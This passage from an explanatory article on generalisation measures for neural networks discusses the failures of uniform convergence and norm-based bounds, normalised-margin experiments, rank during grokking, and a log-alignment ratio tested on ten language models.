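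Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a data set exactly as probable as the original. The weights contain a copy of each example's original noise, so the reversed noise contributes about −200 to the score. The total is about −100, and the classifier gets all 100 reversed examples wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover typical data sets together with the classifiers that training typically produces. It must therefore allow for a difference of about 100 percentage points between a classifier's error on a data set and its test error, even though the test error is almost zero.

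The two proxies cannot help here. With one output, the weight matrix has a single row, so its stable rank is always 1. The squared norm of $w$ is about 30,000, the squared length of an input about 201 and the training margin about 300. The main ratio in norm-based bounds, before adding constants and logarithms, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{201 \times 30{,}000}{300^2 \times 100}} \approx 0.82,$$

which is nowhere near the true error.

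Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns only two-sided bounds, which also restrict how far the training error may exceed the test error. A guarantee for users only has to limit the test error, so a one-sided bound might still work. Nagarajan adds that uniform convergence may work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. If dropout counts as explicit regularisation, the result might not apply to networks trained with it either.

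Dziugaite and colleagues report that Nagarajan and Kolter found state-of-the-art norm-based bounds can increase with more training data, although the actual generalisation gap shrinks. These bounds divide a ratio of norms to margin by the square root of the number of examples. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 40,000 examples therefore halves the bound if the ratio stays the same, but raises it if the ratio more than doubles. The ratio can grow this much if the network needs larger weights to fit the extra examples.

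Dziugaite and colleagues found that measures based on the product of Frobenius norms increased with training set size in some of their networks, mostly shallow ones of limited width. Most of their measures, however, fell as the training set grew. An experiment with a fixed training set, such as that of Jiang and colleagues, could not have revealed an increase with training set size.

### Controlling the margin

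Bartlett and colleagues used spectral norms to rescale margins, so a fair test should consider the margin and the weights together. Ordinary optimisers do not control this rescaled, or normalised, margin, which makes it difficult to tell whether it affects generalisation. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the normalised margin directly in their experiments for *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*.

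Farhang and colleagues found that whether the normalised margin predicted generalisation depended on how they produced the networks. In a standard training setup, test performance closely tracked the normalised margin. But they could also produce networks whose normalised margin had no apparent relation to generalisation, contrary to the theory of Bartlett and colleagues. They suggest that a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, may explain the relation in the standard setup.

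These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation between hyperparameters and norms, because they deliberately changed the quantity of interest. They support the defenders' claim that the normalised margin can matter in ordinary training, but they rule it out as a sufficient explanation of generalisation. They therefore also rule out any explanation in which the spectral norm matters only through that ratio.

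### Measuring layers separately

Several of the failures above came from combining many layers into one number. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, 2021) looked instead for measures that assess individual layers, partly because methods that tune a network layer by layer need them. They report that such measures can be effective and robust across models, data sets, hyperparameters and stages of training. They also released GenProb, a collection of trained models with performance data, for further tests.

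Measuring each layer separately avoids the automatic change with depth that affects sums and products across layers. It may also reveal differences between layers that a sum would hide. But a measure needs only a consistent relation with performance to be effective, so its effectiveness does not by itself show whether stable rank should be high or low.

### Rank and delayed generalisation

Some small networks memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise, which researchers call *grokking*. Grokking allows a cleaner comparison than most because the architecture, data and hyperparameters stay the same while the test accuracy rises from low to nearly perfect. Shehper and Vaswani cite Yunis and colleagues (2024), who found that the effective rank of the weight matrices fell sharply at about the time the validation loss dropped.

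Shehper and Vaswani trained their own two-layer transformers on 12 arithmetic tasks. The weights and activations of these networks also became more concentrated when the networks generalised.

However, spectra also became more concentrated after memorisation on the four of the 12 tasks where networks did not generalise within 50,000 passes through the data. In the networks that did generalise, the spectra continued to concentrate after test accuracy reached 99%. A falling rank therefore accompanies grokking but does not ensure it.

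All these networks were also trained with strong weight decay, which can lower a layer's rank by itself, as in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues. Weight decay might have caused both the lower rank and the better generalisation. Shehper and Vaswani did not change the rank directly, so their results cannot show whether lower rank itself improved generalisation.

### Weights and activations together

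Shehper and Vaswani's main proposal is to measure the weights together with the activations that enter them. Let $W$ have singular values $\sigma_i$ and $n$ inputs. Define

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sum_x (v_i^\top x)^2}{\sum_x \|x\|^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the input direction that $W$ stretches by $\sigma_i$, and the sums over $x$ run over a batch of activations. The numbers $p_i$ describe how the weights divide their energy among the singular directions, and the numbers $q_i$ describe how the activations do. The *log-alignment ratio* combines them:

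$$\text{LAR} = 1 + \tfrac12 \log_n \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

It equals 1 if the weights have rank one and all the activations lie along that single direction. At the start of training, when weights and activations are unrelated, it is about ½. If both are spread evenly over the same $k$ directions, the sum is $1/k$ and

$$k = n^{2(1-\text{LAR})}.$$

For a matrix with 128 inputs, as in the arithmetic experiments, a ratio of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions and 0.72 to about 15. The networks that generalised reached ratios above 0.65, while the others stayed at or below 0.65. At the end of training on the 12 tasks, the formula's estimate of $k$ was close to the number of directions that contained 95% of the activations' variance, with a typical error of about 3 to 5. At memorisation the typical error was about 25, because the activations were still spread over many more directions than the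 formula estimated.

The ratio depends only on the average sizes of the weights, inputs and outputs, which are available during training, so calculating it does not require a singular value decomposition.

### Ten language models

Shehper and Vaswani then trained ten language models of 3 billion parameters, five with Adam and five with Muon. Each model trained on 2 billion tokens in total, drawn from data sets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens. Models trained on the smallest data set saw the same text about 11 times, while those trained on the largest saw only a small part of it, without repeats. The table shows which models overfitted, and how fast the log-alignment ratio of the unembedding matrix fell between steps 6,001 and 7,000 of about 10,000.

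| Data set (tokens) | Adam: overfitted | Adam: fall in LAR | Muon: overfitted | Muon: fall in LAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | Yes | 0.0105 | Yes | 0.0129 |
| 400 million | Yes | 0.0059 | Yes | 0.0141 |
| 800 million | No | 0.0026 | Yes | 0.0058 |
| 1.6 billion | No | 0.0008 | No | 0.0022 |
| 100 billion | No | 0.0010 | No | 0.0023 |

The stable rank of this matrix did not separate the two groups. It equals $1/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the leading direction's share of the energy, so it depends only on that share. The leading direction held 4% to 7% of the energy, and its singular value was about three times the next largest.

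Effective rank, which also reflects the other directions, clearly separated the overfitted models only in the Muon runs. Shehper and Vaswani trained the unembedding matrix with Adam in all ten models, so this difference must come from how the other layers learned or from the weight decay in the Muon runs.

The log-alignment ratio worked better because it includes the activations. Their share along the leading direction, $q_1$, declined in the overfitted models with both optimisers, while $p_1$ declined only with Muon. Suppose $p_1$ is 0.06 and $q_1$ falls from 0.04 to 0.02 in a matrix with 4,096 inputs. The stable rank, $1/p_1$, stays at about 17, but the leading direction's contribution to the ratio, $1 + \tfrac12\log_n(p_1q_1)$, falls from 0.64 to 0.60. Most early signs of overfitting in the ten models came from this contribution. Stable rank therefore included only half the useful information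 and missed the activations' share along the leading direction. Arora and colleagues' theory of noise sensitivity also depends on this kind of alignment.

In the models that did not overfit, the ratio rose from about 0.5 to a peak of 0.68 with Adam and 0.69 with Muon, then declined slowly and levelled off. In the models that overfitted, it declined much faster, starting before the validation loss reached its minimum. The difference between their ratio and that of the model with 100 billion tokens had a similar curve to the generalisation gap. The Adam model with 800 million tokens did not overfit within its 10,000 steps, but its ratio fell faster than in the models with more data, so it may have been close to overfitting.

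This makes the ratio a promising warning sign during training, but not a general way to rank networks. Its absolute value depends on the model's design. When Shehper and Vaswani used the same matrix for the input and output tokens, the ratio peaked at only about 0.56. The ratio can also fail to reflect differences in quality unrelated to overfitting. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of gradually reducing it raised the final loss from 1.75 to 1.80, but did not noticeably change the ratio.

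Weight decay probably does not explain the main pattern, since adding it to two of the Adam runs barely changed the ratio. The evidence is still a correlation from ten runs of one architecture, and those runs include no comparison with and without dropout.
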